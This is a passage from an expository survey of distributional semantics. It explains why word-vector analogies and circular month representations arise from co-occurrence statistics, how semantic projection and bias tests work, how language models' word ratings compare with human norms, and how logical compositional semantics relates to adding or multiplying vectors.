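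The same account helps explain why offsets are noisy. Karkada and colleagues compared offsets within one relation at a time, using about 30 word pairs such as *went* and *going*. Each set of offsets looked like one shared direction plus random variation. A handful of strong patterns supplied most of the shared direction, and for past tenses many of these related to history or change over time. Adding dimensions at first captures more of the shared direction, but later dimensions mostly add noise. Accuracy doesn't always fall, because the words also move further apart. *Japan* plus *Paris* minus *France* may land further from *Tokyo* than before, but *Tokyo* may still be the nearest word.

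### Words as bundles of attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer a simple reason why the strong patterns should produce parallelograms. They treat a word as a bundle of attributes, each present (+1) or absent (−1), and assume that each attribute affects the word's contexts independently of the others. The ratio of two words' actual co-occurrence rate to the rate expected by chance is then a product with one factor per attribute, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per attribute.

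In the simplest case, the attributes royal and female each apply to half of the vocabulary. With invented numbers, two words that match on royalty might co-occur 1.6 times as often as they otherwise would, and two that differ 0.4 times as often. For gender, the factors are 4/3 and 2/3. *King* and *queen* match on royalty but differ on gender, so they co-occur at 1.6 × 2/3 = 1.07 times the chance rate. *King* and *woman* differ on both, which gives 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.27.

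Write rᵢ and fᵢ for the royal and female attributes of word i. The logarithm of these products is

PMI(i, j) = δ + γᵣ rᵢrⱼ + γ_f fᵢfⱼ

where γ is half the logarithm of the ratio between an attribute's two factors. This makes γᵣ = ½ log 4 = 0.69 and γ_f = ½ log 2 = 0.35, and δ is a constant. The expression is bilinear, which means that with word j held fixed it is linear in the attributes of word i, and vice versa. To reproduce it with dot products, give each word the coordinates √γᵣ rᵢ and √γ_f fᵢ:

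| | royal | female | first coordinate | second coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *man* | −1 | −1 | −0.83 | −0.59 |
| *woman* | −1 | +1 | −0.83 | +0.59 |
| *king* | +1 | −1 | +0.83 | −0.59 |
| *queen* | +1 | +1 | +0.83 | +0.59 |

The constant δ adds a third coordinate that is the same for every word and cancels in any subtraction. *King* minus *man* plus *woman* is (0.83, 0.59), which is exactly the vector for *queen*. The vectors are linear in the attributes, so any sum or difference that holds for the attributes also holds for the vectors. The two coordinates are also the two strongest patterns in the table after the constant. A model limited to one of them would keep royalty and give *king* and *queen* the same vector. This is why different analogies start to work at different numbers of dimensions.

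The logarithm matters because the raw ratios contain products of attributes, such as royal times female, which distort the parallelogram unless all the attributes are weak and about equally strong. Vectors from the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio also did better on analogies than vectors from the ratio itself when both were built from Wikipedia.

Earlier explanations needed stronger or less plausible assumptions. In *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015), Sanjeev Arora and colleagues modeled a text's topic as a point drifting slowly through space in a random walk. At each moment, words whose vectors point toward the topic are more likely to appear. If the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, the dot product of two of them is proportional to their PMI. Korchinski and colleagues object that an even spread would make the leading eigenvalues of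 the PMI table all equal, while in real text they vary widely. The assumption also doesn't explain why the strongest patterns in real tables line up with relations such as gender. Another account derived parallelograms from a condition on how the four words paraphrase each other, but Fournier and Dunbar showed that real text does not meet the condition.

The attribute model also explains an odd result from 2020, when Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues found that analogies still worked after they removed from the corpus every sentence containing both words of a pair such as *king* and *queen*. A model with 12 attributes has 4,096 words, and each has just one partner that differs from it only in gender. Erasing those pairs therefore changes only one of the 4,096 cells in each word's row of the co-occurrence matrix. The other cells still contain the evidence that *king* is male, such as how often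 it occurs with *beard*, *brother* or *his*. Korchinski and colleagues found the same with Wikipedia counts, and in simulations the parallelograms survived even the removal of 85% of the vocabulary.

The independence assumption is an idealization, as they acknowledge. A word like *bank* has several meanings that share one vector. Some attributes apply only to words that already have another. For example, a word must name an animal to name a mammal. Attributes can also interact. *Queen* differs from *king* in more than gender, because it also appears in texts about bees, where *king* doesn't occur, and in texts about chess, where *king* means a different piece.

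Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, provide a way to say how much interaction is too much. They consider two concepts and let ν be the strength of the interaction between them divided by the strength of the concept under study, here gender. The cosine between the two gender offsets is then

(1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

With no interaction, the cosine is 1 and the parallelogram is exact. When ν reaches one third, the cosine drops to 0.5 and *king* replaces *queen* as the nearest word. A fairly modest interaction is enough to make the literal analogy fail while leaving a clear common direction. Yang and colleagues note that the cosine rarely reaches 1 in real networks of any kind.

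### Months, years and places

Unlike either-or attributes such as royal and female, time and place are continuous, and they produce curves in vector space. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that how often two months co-occur in Wikipedia, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on the number of months between them. For example, January is about as strongly associated with February as November is with December. They call this translation symmetry, because shifting the whole calendar by a month leaves the statistics unchanged.

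The symmetry determines the shape. If a shift leaves the table unchanged, it must also preserve the table's patterns, apart from mixing patterns of equal strength. The patterns with this property are waves that complete a whole number of cycles in a year, and each comes as a sine and a cosine of equal strength. Leaving out a constant factor, the vector for month t (from 1 to 12) is

w(t) = [a₁ cos(2πt/12), a₁ sin(2πt/12), a₂ cos(4πt/12), a₂ sin(4πt/12), …]

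The first two coordinates put the months on a circle, 30 degrees apart. The next pair of coordinates traces a circle twice a year, the pair after that traces one three times, and so on.

How large each wave is depends on how the association between months fades with distance. In Wikipedia it fades roughly exponentially, and for many evenly spaced points the amplitudes are then

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

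where σ is the distance, in half-years, over which the association falls by a factor of about 2.7. Faster waves are always smaller. If σ were three months, the twice-a-year wave would be a little more than half as large as the once-a-year wave. A plot of the two main directions therefore shows a clean circle, and a third direction bends it up and down like the rim of a potato chip. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports such a ripple for the months.

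Years don't repeat in a cycle, so their vectors form an open curve. Its coordinates are again waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. The curve for 1700 to 2020 bends into an open loop in its two main directions and ripples in the others. In vectors from Wikipedia, the curve has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that they are no longer interchangeable with other years.

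Places vary in two dimensions. Karkada and colleagues built an artificial table of co-occurrences for the 48 contiguous US states, based only on the distances between the states' centers. Its strongest patterns vary slowly across the map, for example from one coast to the other, and the patterns in real word vectors look much the same.

This also explains an earlier finding by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who used a linear probe to recover the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's internal vectors. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained on a model's vectors to test what information they contain. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the coordinates, but a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and therefore a date or a latitude. A few slow waves already do this fairly well, and each faster wave improves the resolution. Karkada and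 colleagues confirmed the predicted rate of improvement on the years from 1900 to 2020, using probes trained on half of those years.

The theory matches real vectors well, though not perfectly. The static vectors came from 2.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. *May* had to be excluded when finding the main directions because it is also a verb. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves well but usually misses their overall scale. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the test for months on a much smaller corpus of 17 million tokens. A table that depended only on the interval between months accounted for 87% of the variation in the real table, and the median step between months was 31 degrees.

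Karkada and colleagues then examined Gemma 2 2B, a small language model that Google released in 2024. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded its internal vector for the last token. The same circle and the same rippled curve appeared. *May* caused no trouble here because the rest of the prompt shows that it means the month. Other departures came from how the model splits text into tokens. It reads years digit by digit, so 1735 and 1835 get similar vectors, and the strongest pattern among the states separated two-token names, such as *New York*, from one-token names. The theory applies to word vectors and nobody has proved it for language models, so the match is only evidence that the shapes in these models come from the same statistics.

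### Removing the months' co-occurrences

The months still form a circle in the right order after the data on how often they co-occur with each other is removed. Karkada and colleagues tested this with a Wikipedia co-occurrence table covering 25,000 words, in which they replaced every month-month value with the value for unrelated words. After they compressed the table to 1,000 dimensions, even the dot products between months were close to the erased values.

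Other words are seasonal too. *Ski* occurs more with *December* than with *August*, and *beach* and *hurricane* do the opposite. If each such word has its own peak in the year and becomes less frequent with distance from that peak, the PMI of any two seasonal words depends only on how far apart their peaks are. The whole seasonal vocabulary then has the same symmetry as the months. Its once-a-year wave is one of the strong patterns in the table, and it gets stronger as the number of seasonal words grows. Only 144 of the table's 625 million cells pair one month with another, and erasing those cells barely changes the wave.

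This depends on compression. Vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce the altered table exactly would also reproduce the erased cells, and the months would look unrelated. With fewer dimensions, the model has to represent *December* mainly through patterns the word shares with many others. In the same way, *coffee* and *tea* became similar in the earlier example because *cocoa* linked *mug* to *cup*.

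A smaller experiment supports the explanation. Karkada and colleagues made a table of only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, again with the month-month cells erased, and the months came out in order. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from *one* to *seventeen*, the months did not come out in order.

The order of the months can therefore be recovered from a corpus even if no sentence states that March follows February, or even mentions both. The same is true of less familiar facts. Storan and colleagues counted co-occurrences of the names of celestial objects in four old astronomy books, 131,000 tokens in all, and the resulting vectors roughly recovered where the objects are in the sky. The median cosine between an object's recovered and true positions was 0.68. Neither the attribute model nor the theory of curves covers hierarchies, such as that of animals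 and mammals, but *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces their geometry to co-occurrence as well.

### Having the shape and using it

Text statistics contain a good deal of the structure of the world, and word vectors capture it. Whether this amounts to meaning is a separate question. A language model may also contain this structure without using it. A table of static word vectors contains the circle of months even though it performs no computation, so finding the same circle inside a language model could just mean that the model has learned the same statistics.

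To test whether a model uses a shape, researchers have to change the internal vectors and see how the output changes. The evidence so far is mixed. According to *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026), Joshua Engels and colleagues found that models answer questions such as "what day is 5 days after Friday?" by rotating the circle of weekdays. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, distances along the weekday circle roughly match the differences between the model's answers. But Feucht and colleagues concluded in 2026 that Llama does this kind of arithmetic by ordinary base-10 addition, even though the circle is there.

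Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, asked whether the points between two weekdays have any meaning in Llama 3.1 8B. A continuous circle suggests that the point halfway from Monday to Tuesday means something like Monday night. They moved the vector for a weekday around the circle in equal steps, early in the model's processing. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, so the model seems to treat the circle as seven separate states. The vectors for tens of thousands of weekday mentions in ordinary web text also clustered at the seven days and left the gaps empty.

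Mentioning a time of day moved a weekday's vector toward the neighboring day by at most 6 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Gupta and colleagues then used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Pushing the vector for *Wednesday* along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted. Pushing it equally far in a direction outside the circle's plane that separates late hours from early ones shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

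## What do word vectors capture of human word knowledge, and what do they miss?

Psychologists have spent decades measuring what people know about words, mostly by asking them to rate words on numerical scales. If word vectors contain the same knowledge, researchers should be able to calculate the ratings from the vectors. This works surprisingly well for some kinds of knowledge, but cosine similarity does not clearly distinguish several relations that people easily tell apart. Large language models can answer the rating questions directly. Their ratings are close to people's on many questions, but less so on those about the senses and bodily movement.

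### Similar, or just associated?

*Cup* and *mug* are similar because they name the same kind of thing, whereas *cup* and *coffee* are only associated, since cups and coffee tend to turn up together. For years the most popular test of word vectors, WordSim-353, did not separate these relations. Its instructions asked for a "similarity score" but described the top of the scale as "VERY closely related". Raters gave *coffee* and *cup* 6.8 out of 10, a higher score than they gave *car* and *train*. The best model's scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.71, while two individual raters agreed with each other at only 0.61, so the problem looked nearly solved.

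Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) built a harder test, *SimLex-999*. It combines 99 unassociated word pairs with 900 pairs that are associated to some degree, taken from a study in which people wrote down the first word that another word brought to mind. About 50 people rated how similar the words in each pair were. Their instructions gave *cup* and *mug* as an example of synonyms, and *car* and *crash* as an example of words that are related but not similar. Raters were fairly consistent, with an average correlation of 0.67 between two raters. When another 100 people rated the WordSim pairs under the new instructions, the average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07.

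The models of 2014 did much worse on this test, with correlations between 0.098 and 0.414. Hill and colleagues tested neural models on the 333 most strongly associated pairs, and all of them did worse there than on the full set, which suggests that association caused some of their errors. The comparison with 0.67 also favors the models, because that figure compares one rater with another, whereas a model's scores are compared with an average over many raters, which contains less noise.

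Association causes trouble because words that occur together also share neighbors, and cosine similarity compares the contexts of two words rather than whether they occur together. In "She poured the hot coffee into a chipped mug", a wide window gives both *coffee* and *mug* the neighbors *poured* and *hot*. After thousands of such sentences, their vectors are fairly close.

Word vectors often treat associated words as similar, and using grammatical relations as contexts instead of nearby words partly corrects this. In "She poured coffee into the mug", *coffee* is the object of *poured* and *mug* is not, so the two words no longer share that context. Hill and colleagues found that skip-gram vectors trained on grammatical relations matched human similarity ratings better than ordinary ones from the same corpus, with a comparatively large gain on strongly associated pairs. Narrowing the window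 from ten words to two made almost no difference to word2vec's performance.

### Opposites and categories

SimLex raters scored the similarity of *smart* and *dumb* at 0.60 out of 10, and that of *shrink* and *grow* at 0.23. Word vectors tend to place such opposites close together because they fit the same sentences. Anyone who can say "The soup is too hot" can also say "The soup is too cold", so *cold* is an excellent substitute for *hot* by Harris's replacement test. Both words are adjectives that describe temperature, and both can describe people's moods. They name opposite ends of the scale, but this difference shows up only in a minority of contexts, such as those involving *steam* or *ice*. Cosine similarity combines all the contexts, so the many shared ones outweigh the few that distinguish the two words.

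Cosine similarity also cannot show which of two words is more general. "She has a dog" entails "She has an animal", but not the reverse, because dogs are only one kind of animal. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so cos(dog, animal) equals cos(animal, dog) however good the vectors are.

An asymmetric measure can help identify which of two words is narrower. Maayan Geffet and Ido Dagan proposed in 2005 that if one word entails another, most contexts of the narrower word should also be contexts of the broader word. Suppose *dog* occurs with *feed*, *vet*, *wild* and *leash*, and *animal* with *feed*, *vet*, *wild*, *zoo*, *species* and *farm*. Three of the four contexts of *dog* also occur with *animal*, but only three of the six contexts of *animal* occur with *dog*, which suggests that *dog* is narrower. In real text, though, many contexts of *dog* are missing from those of *animal* because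 speakers usually pick the more specific word. For example, people say "I walked the dog" and hardly ever "I walked the animal".

### Putting animals on a scale

People can also compare the same two things in different respects. Dolphins and alligators are similar in size, but alligators are far more dangerous, and a single cosine cannot reflect both facts. Osgood and colleagues avoided this problem in the 1950s by using separate rating scales. *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) showed how to find such scales in an existing vector space without new training.

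Their method, semantic projection, draws a line from *small* to *large* and reads off where each animal falls along it. In symbols,

size = large − small

position of horse = (horse · size) / |size|

Subtracting one antonym's vector from the other's removes what the two words share, leaving their differences. In an invented example, each word's vector has two coordinates. The first measures how often the word occurs in talk about size of any kind, and the second measures whether that talk is about large things.

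| | first coordinate | second coordinate | projected onto *large* alone | projected onto *large* − *small* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *small* | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 1 |
| *large* | 3 | 3 | 4.2 | 3 |
| *mouse* | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| *horse* | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The vectors for *small* and *large* have a cosine of 0.89, so by that measure the words are near-synonyms. Projecting the vectors for *mouse* and *horse* onto *large* alone ranks *mouse* higher, because it comes up more often in talk about size. Projecting them onto the difference between the *large* and *small* vectors gives the correct order.

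Grand and colleagues tested the method on GloVe vectors with 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by size, sports by danger and names by gender. The combinations came from nine categories, most with 50 words, and 17 features. To depend less on any single word, they averaged the nine lines that connect each of *small*, *little* and *tiny* to each of *large*, *big* and *huge*, and did the same for the other features. For each combination, 25 people rated the category's words for the feature on a sliding scale.

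The projections correlated with the human ratings at a median of 0.47, and above 0.5 for 25 of the 52 combinations. They put pairs of items from a category in the same order as people did 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The results were statistically significant on both measures for 32 of the 52. The correlation was highest for names by gender, at 0.94. The method failed on cities by cost (−0.15) and on whether professions work indoors or outdoors (−0.12). Disagreement among the raters explains little of this variation. As in the invented example, both ends of the scale were necessary. With only one end, the median correlation was 0.06.

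The lines for a single feature were far from parallel. In *Semantic projection*, the study's preprint, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) reported that each line had an average cosine of 0.53 with the mean of the other eight, compared with about 0.10 for lines for different features. This fits earlier findings on analogies, where the offsets within a relation share a direction but vary a great deal around it. The researchers also checked whether a few extreme items, such as whales and mice, produced the correlations. Removing the ten most extreme items from each combination that worked lowered the median correlation only from 0.62 to 0.50, and people also agreed less with each other about the remaining items.

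Word vectors can rank alligators as more dangerous than dolphins even if no sentence in the corpus compares them. Such rankings are much less reliable than asking a person, and nothing in the vectors indicates which scales will produce accurate rankings.

### Defaults that nobody states

The same arithmetic can reveal attitudes that people might not admit to. Psychologists study these with the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures. For example, it compares their speed when flowers and pleasant words share a response key with their speed when insects and pleasant words do. Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan devised an equivalent for vectors, the Word Embedding Association Test, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017).

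The test uses two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The association of a single word w is

s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

and the size of the effect is

d = [mean of s(x) over X − mean of s(y) over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

A positive d means the X words are closer to the A words than the Y words are. If every vector has length 1, s(w) is the dot product of w with the average A vector minus the average B vector. The test is therefore closely related to semantic projection, with a line running from unpleasant to pleasant instead of from small to large.

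GloVe vectors trained on web text associated pleasant words more strongly with flowers than with insects, and more strongly with names common among white Americans than with names common among Black Americans. Many people show the same associations in the Implicit Association Test. Across 50 occupations, the strength of an occupation's association with female words in the vectors correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of its workers who were women.

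That last result is a fairly accurate summary of the labor market. Few texts set out to report that most nurses are women, but the vectors reflect it because writers use *she* more often around *nurse*. The result for names reflects prejudice, and it arises in the same way. Co-occurrence counts record which words people use together, not whether they have good reason to. A system that uses text to fill in what a speaker takes for granted will therefore absorb a culture's prejudices along with its common sense, and it needs another source of information to separate them.

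### The senses and the body

People who are blind from birth learn a good deal about color from conversation, including which colors are similar. How much a system trained on text should know about how things look, smell and feel is therefore an open question. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four language models (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini) with people on about 4,442 words.

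The human ratings came from two existing collections. The Glasgow Norms include ratings of how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a word is. The Lancaster Norms contain ratings of how much people experience a concept through each of six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions of five parts of the body. The models got nearly the same instructions as the human raters. When asked how much they experienced something by smelling it, the models kept replying that they had no body, so Xu and colleagues asked how much humans experience it that way.

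Xu and colleagues used agreement between individual people as their benchmark. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-sensorimotor (7 dimensions) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sensory (6 dimensions) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
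| Motor (5 dimensions) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, a preprint by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), reports correlations between GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's ratings of words and average human ratings. For how pleasant a word is, both models' correlations were above 0.90. For actions of the foot or leg, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4. The median correlations across all the sensory and motor dimensions were 0.35 and 0.57, compared with 0.64 and 0.77 for the other dimensions.

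Looking at one dimension at a time can hide how words relate overall. *Pasta* and *roses* both score high for smell, but *pasta* is much more like *noodles* once taste and appearance count too. Xu and colleagues also treated each word's ratings as a vector, calculated the distances between all the words, and compared the models' distances with people's. For the OpenAI models, agreement was slightly lower for the senses than for the non-sensorimotor dimensions and far lower for movement. For the Google models, it was equally poor for the senses and for movement. In this comparison, then, mainly the OpenAI results support the claim that models capture movement least well.

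These models date from about 2023, and newer ones have largely closed the gap on the senses. In *The Grounding Gap* (May 2026), Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou asked 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, using statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion." On the five sensory dimensions, Gemini 3 Flash's ratings had an average correlation of 0.89 with people's. Across all 14, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, at 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.87 between two groups of people. Size made a large difference to sensory ratings, as the correlation for Google's Gemma 3 rose from −0.09 with 4 billion parameters to 0.70 with 27 billion.

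Movement remained a weak point, with Gemini 3 Flash scoring only 0.19 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.12. But this part of the test was a single question about self-motion, and the much smaller Gemma 3 12B scored 0.69 on it, so some of the stronger models may have interpreted the question differently from the human raters. The high scores also call for some caution, because the human ratings have been public since 2017 and may have been in the training data.

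### What comes to mind without being asked

Chlapanis and colleagues also asked the same 21 models to list four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The instructions gave *hug*, *friends*, *joy* and *sun* as example answers for *sympathy*. Unlike a rating question, this task doesn't tell the model which aspect of the word to consider. Ten people per word had done the same task in an earlier German study.

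A language model then sorted the answers into four categories: sensorimotor (*hug*), social (*friends*), internal state or emotion (*joy*), and verbal association (*sun*). Chlapanis and colleagues calculated the share of each noun's answers that fell in each category. To measure agreement, they correlated the models' shares with people's across all the nouns, separately for each category, and averaged the four correlations. To score well, a model has to give emotional answers, for example, for the same nouns as people do, not just equally often overall.

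| | Internal states and emotions | Verbal associations | Correlation with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (estimate for two groups) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

The best of the 21 models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.375. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and models from different companies agreed with each other much more than with people. A second experiment, with 235 other abstract words and different categories, gave almost the same result. The best model scored 0.37, and people scored 0.92. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the problem is specific to abstract concepts, because the models did better on concrete words. But the best score on concrete words was only 0.53, still well below the same human benchmark.

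Several simple explanations failed. The scores barely changed when two of the researchers sorted three models' answers by hand. Asking for 8 or 12 properties instead of 4 left emotional answers at about half the human rate or less. Telling the models to write the first things an ordinary person would think of raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 0.34 but did not improve GPT-5.4's. Asking them to draw on personal memories made all three models do worse.

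Training after the initial next-token stage may be partly responsible. Two small models that had not yet learned to follow instructions scored 0.41 and 0.45, compared with 0.37 and 0.36 for their finished versions on the same prompt. The earlier versions still gave far too many verbal associations, and they could not do the task without extra examples, which may have influenced their answers.

On the 93 nouns that appeared in both the rating and listing tasks, the models reached on average 78% of the human benchmark when rating and 32% when listing. They can report that a word has to do with emotion, but they tend not to mention emotion when they choose which properties to list. Artificially strengthening an emotion-related feature inside one small Gemma model made it list more emotional properties, so the relevant information can influence its answers. Similarly, a model can represent the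 weekdays as a circle without using that circle for every task that involves weekdays.

Unstated expectations depend on this kind of unprompted knowledge. A manager who asks an assistant to cut a letter to one page expects the assistant to keep the meeting date without being asked how important it is. But listing associations is an artificial task with no goal, and a request to shorten a letter gives a model far more context than the single word *sympathy*. A low score on the listing task is a reason to test models on real requests, but it isn't evidence that they would fail them.

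### Do pictures help?

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from both images and text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. Xu and colleagues found that the models with visual training were closer to people on dimensions related to vision. In the preprint, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4 on how visual a word is, and from 0.26 to 0.91 on how easy it is to imagine. GPT-4 improved more on dimensions that were more strongly related to vision in the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.77 over the 18 dimensions. The pattern weakened or disappeared when Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis with less related dimensions in place of vision.

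This suggests that images helped, but as Xu and colleagues acknowledged, GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, most of which OpenAI has not made public. A generally more capable model might also have improved most where its predecessor was weakest.

In the closest thing to a controlled comparison, however, the text-only models did better. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in versions with and without vision, and Chlapanis and colleagues tested both at two sizes. On the rating task, the text-only model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.70 and the one with vision scored 0.52. At 4 billion, the scores were 0.51 and 0.46. The text-only versions were also better at listing properties. The paired models may also differ in their training data and later tuning, so the result doesn't show that training on images does harm. But the text-only 8-billion-parameter model's ratings on the sensory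 dimensions had a correlation of 0.81 with people's, so a model can give largely human-like answers about color, taste and touch without being trained on pictures.

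## What does compositional semantics add to word vectors?

The easiest way to make a vector for a sentence is to add up the vectors of its words. But the order of a sum doesn't matter, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector even though they mean different things. Averaging the vectors has the same problem, because an average is the sum divided by the number of words.

Compositional semantics is the study of how the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they combine. Its main tools come from logic, which easily handles word order, negation and words like *every*. But logic contains very little about what individual nouns and verbs mean, which word vectors capture well. Around 2010, several research groups tried to combine logic with word vectors, with partial success.

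### The principle of compositionality

According to the principle of compositionality, the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on the way syntax combines them. Philosophers associate the principle with the German logician Gottlob Frege. *Composition in Distributional Models of Semantics* (Mitchell and Lapata, 2010) points out that Frege also warned against asking for the meaning of a word outside a statement, which nearly reverses the principle.

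The main argument for the principle is that people can understand far more sentences than they could have learned one at a time. A thousand nouns and a thousand transitive verbs are enough for a billion sentences of the form "dogs chase cats", even without adding adjectives or joining sentences with *and*. An English speaker can understand almost any of them at first sight, including "librarians tickle submarines", so speakers must work out the meanings from the words and the grammar. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that these abilities also come in groups, so that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John".

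Mitchell and Lapata write the combination of two expressions u and v as

p = f(u, v, R, K)

where R is the syntactic relation between them and K is whatever else the hearer knows. They include K because people often get more out of a sentence than its words and grammar put in. Unstated expectations depend heavily on K, since no rule of grammar tells a listener that soup from the freezer needs to thaw. Mitchell and Lapata set K aside in their own experiments so that they could study the simpler parts first.

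### How logic handles "every dog barks"

In the early 1970s the American logician Richard Montague showed how to treat parts of English as a formal language. In his framework, each grammar rule that joins two expressions has a matching rule that joins their meanings. *Composing or Not Composing?* (2024) describes this mapping from syntax to semantics, which mathematicians call a homomorphism, as the basis of meaning in the framework.

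Meanings in this system are things, truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) and functions, which are rules that take an input and return an output. In a simplified version:

- A name denotes a thing. *Rex* denotes a particular dog.
- A noun or an intransitive verb denotes a function from things to truth values, which logicians call a predicate. dog(x) is 1 if x is a dog and 0 if not, and barks(x) is 1 if x barks and 0 if not.
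- *Not* denotes a function that swaps the truth values, so not(1) = 0 and not(0) = 1.
- *Every* denotes a function that takes two predicates, one after the other. every(P)(Q) is 1 if Q(x) = 1 for every x that has P(x) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

"Rex barks" needs one step. Applying the verb's function to the dog gives barks(Rex), which is 1 exactly when Rex barks.

"Every dog barks" needs two steps. The grammar groups *every* with *dog*, so the first step is every(dog). This is a function that still needs a second predicate, and it returns 1 for any predicate that is true of all dogs, such as *breathes*. The second step supplies *barks*:

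every(dog)(barks) = 1 exactly when barks(x) = 1 for every x with dog(x) = 1

For "not every dog barks", we apply *not* to the result. The formula above gives 0 as soon as there is one silent dog, so

not(every(dog)(barks)) = 1 exactly when some x has dog(x) = 1 and barks(x) = 0

These two lines are the truth conditions of the two sentences. In a world containing only two dogs, Rex and Bella, and a cat, Tom, they apply as follows.

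| Who barks | "Every dog barks" | "Not every dog barks" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rex and Bella | true | false |
| Rex only | false | true |
| Rex, Bella and Tom | true | false |
| nobody | false | true |

In a world with no dogs, "every dog barks" counts as true, because there is no silent dog to make it false. Most people find this odd. One explanation is that a speaker who says "every dog" takes it for granted that dogs exist, but that this assumption is not part of the sentence's truth conditions.

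Compositional semantics also handles word order. A transitive verb denotes a function that takes first the object and then the subject. If Rex bites Sam and Sam doesn't bite Rex, bites(Sam)(Rex) is 1 and bites(Rex)(Sam) is 0.

Entailments follow from truth conditions. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. "Every dog barks" and "Rex is a dog" together entail "Rex barks", because dog(Rex) = 1 and every x with dog(x) = 1 also has barks(x) = 1. "Not every dog barks" entails "some dog doesn't bark", because it is true only if some x has dog(x) = 1 and barks(x) = 0. "Every dog barks" also entails "every poodle barks", because anything with poodle(x) = 1 has dog(x) = 1 too. *Not* reverses the direction of this last inference. "Not every poodle barks" entails "not every dog barks", because a poodle that doesn't bark is also a dog that doesn't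 bark.

### What the logic leaves out

The inference about poodles relied on the fact that all poodles are dogs, which someone has to add because the logic doesn't supply it. If we replace *dog* with *cat* throughout, every step of the derivation remains valid, because the two words differ only in that one denotes dog(x) and the other cat(x). The system doesn't specify which things are dogs, or that dogs are more like cats than like agreements.

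Kennington (2026) raises the same objection with a color word in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. We can write gray(x) in logic, but a computer still can't determine when gray(x) should be true. Semanticists can write such entries by hand, but Westera and Boleda (2019) note in *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment* that this doesn't scale.

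Word vectors have nearly the opposite strengths to compositional semantics. They place *dog* close to *cat* without a semanticist having to specify that the words are related, and they express degrees of similarity, which truth values cannot. But adding vectors ignores word order, so *dog bites man* and *man bites dog* get the same result.

### Adding and multiplying

In *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, Mitchell and Lapata (2008) made the first systematic comparison of ways to combine word vectors. They looked at addition and at elementwise multiplication, which multiplies each entry of one vector by the corresponding entry of the other. Their invented example combines the vectors for *horse* and *run*, which hold co-occurrence counts for five context words.

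| | *animal* | *stable* | *village* | *gallop* | *jockey* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *horse* | 0 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| *run* | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| added | 1 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 4 |
| multiplied | 0 | 48 | 8 | 40 | 0 |

Adding the two vectors combines the contexts of both words. Multiplying them keeps only the contexts the words share, so *stable* and *gallop* stand out much more clearly from *village*. It also removes *jockey*, because *run* never occurred with it, even though jockeys have a lot to do with running horses.

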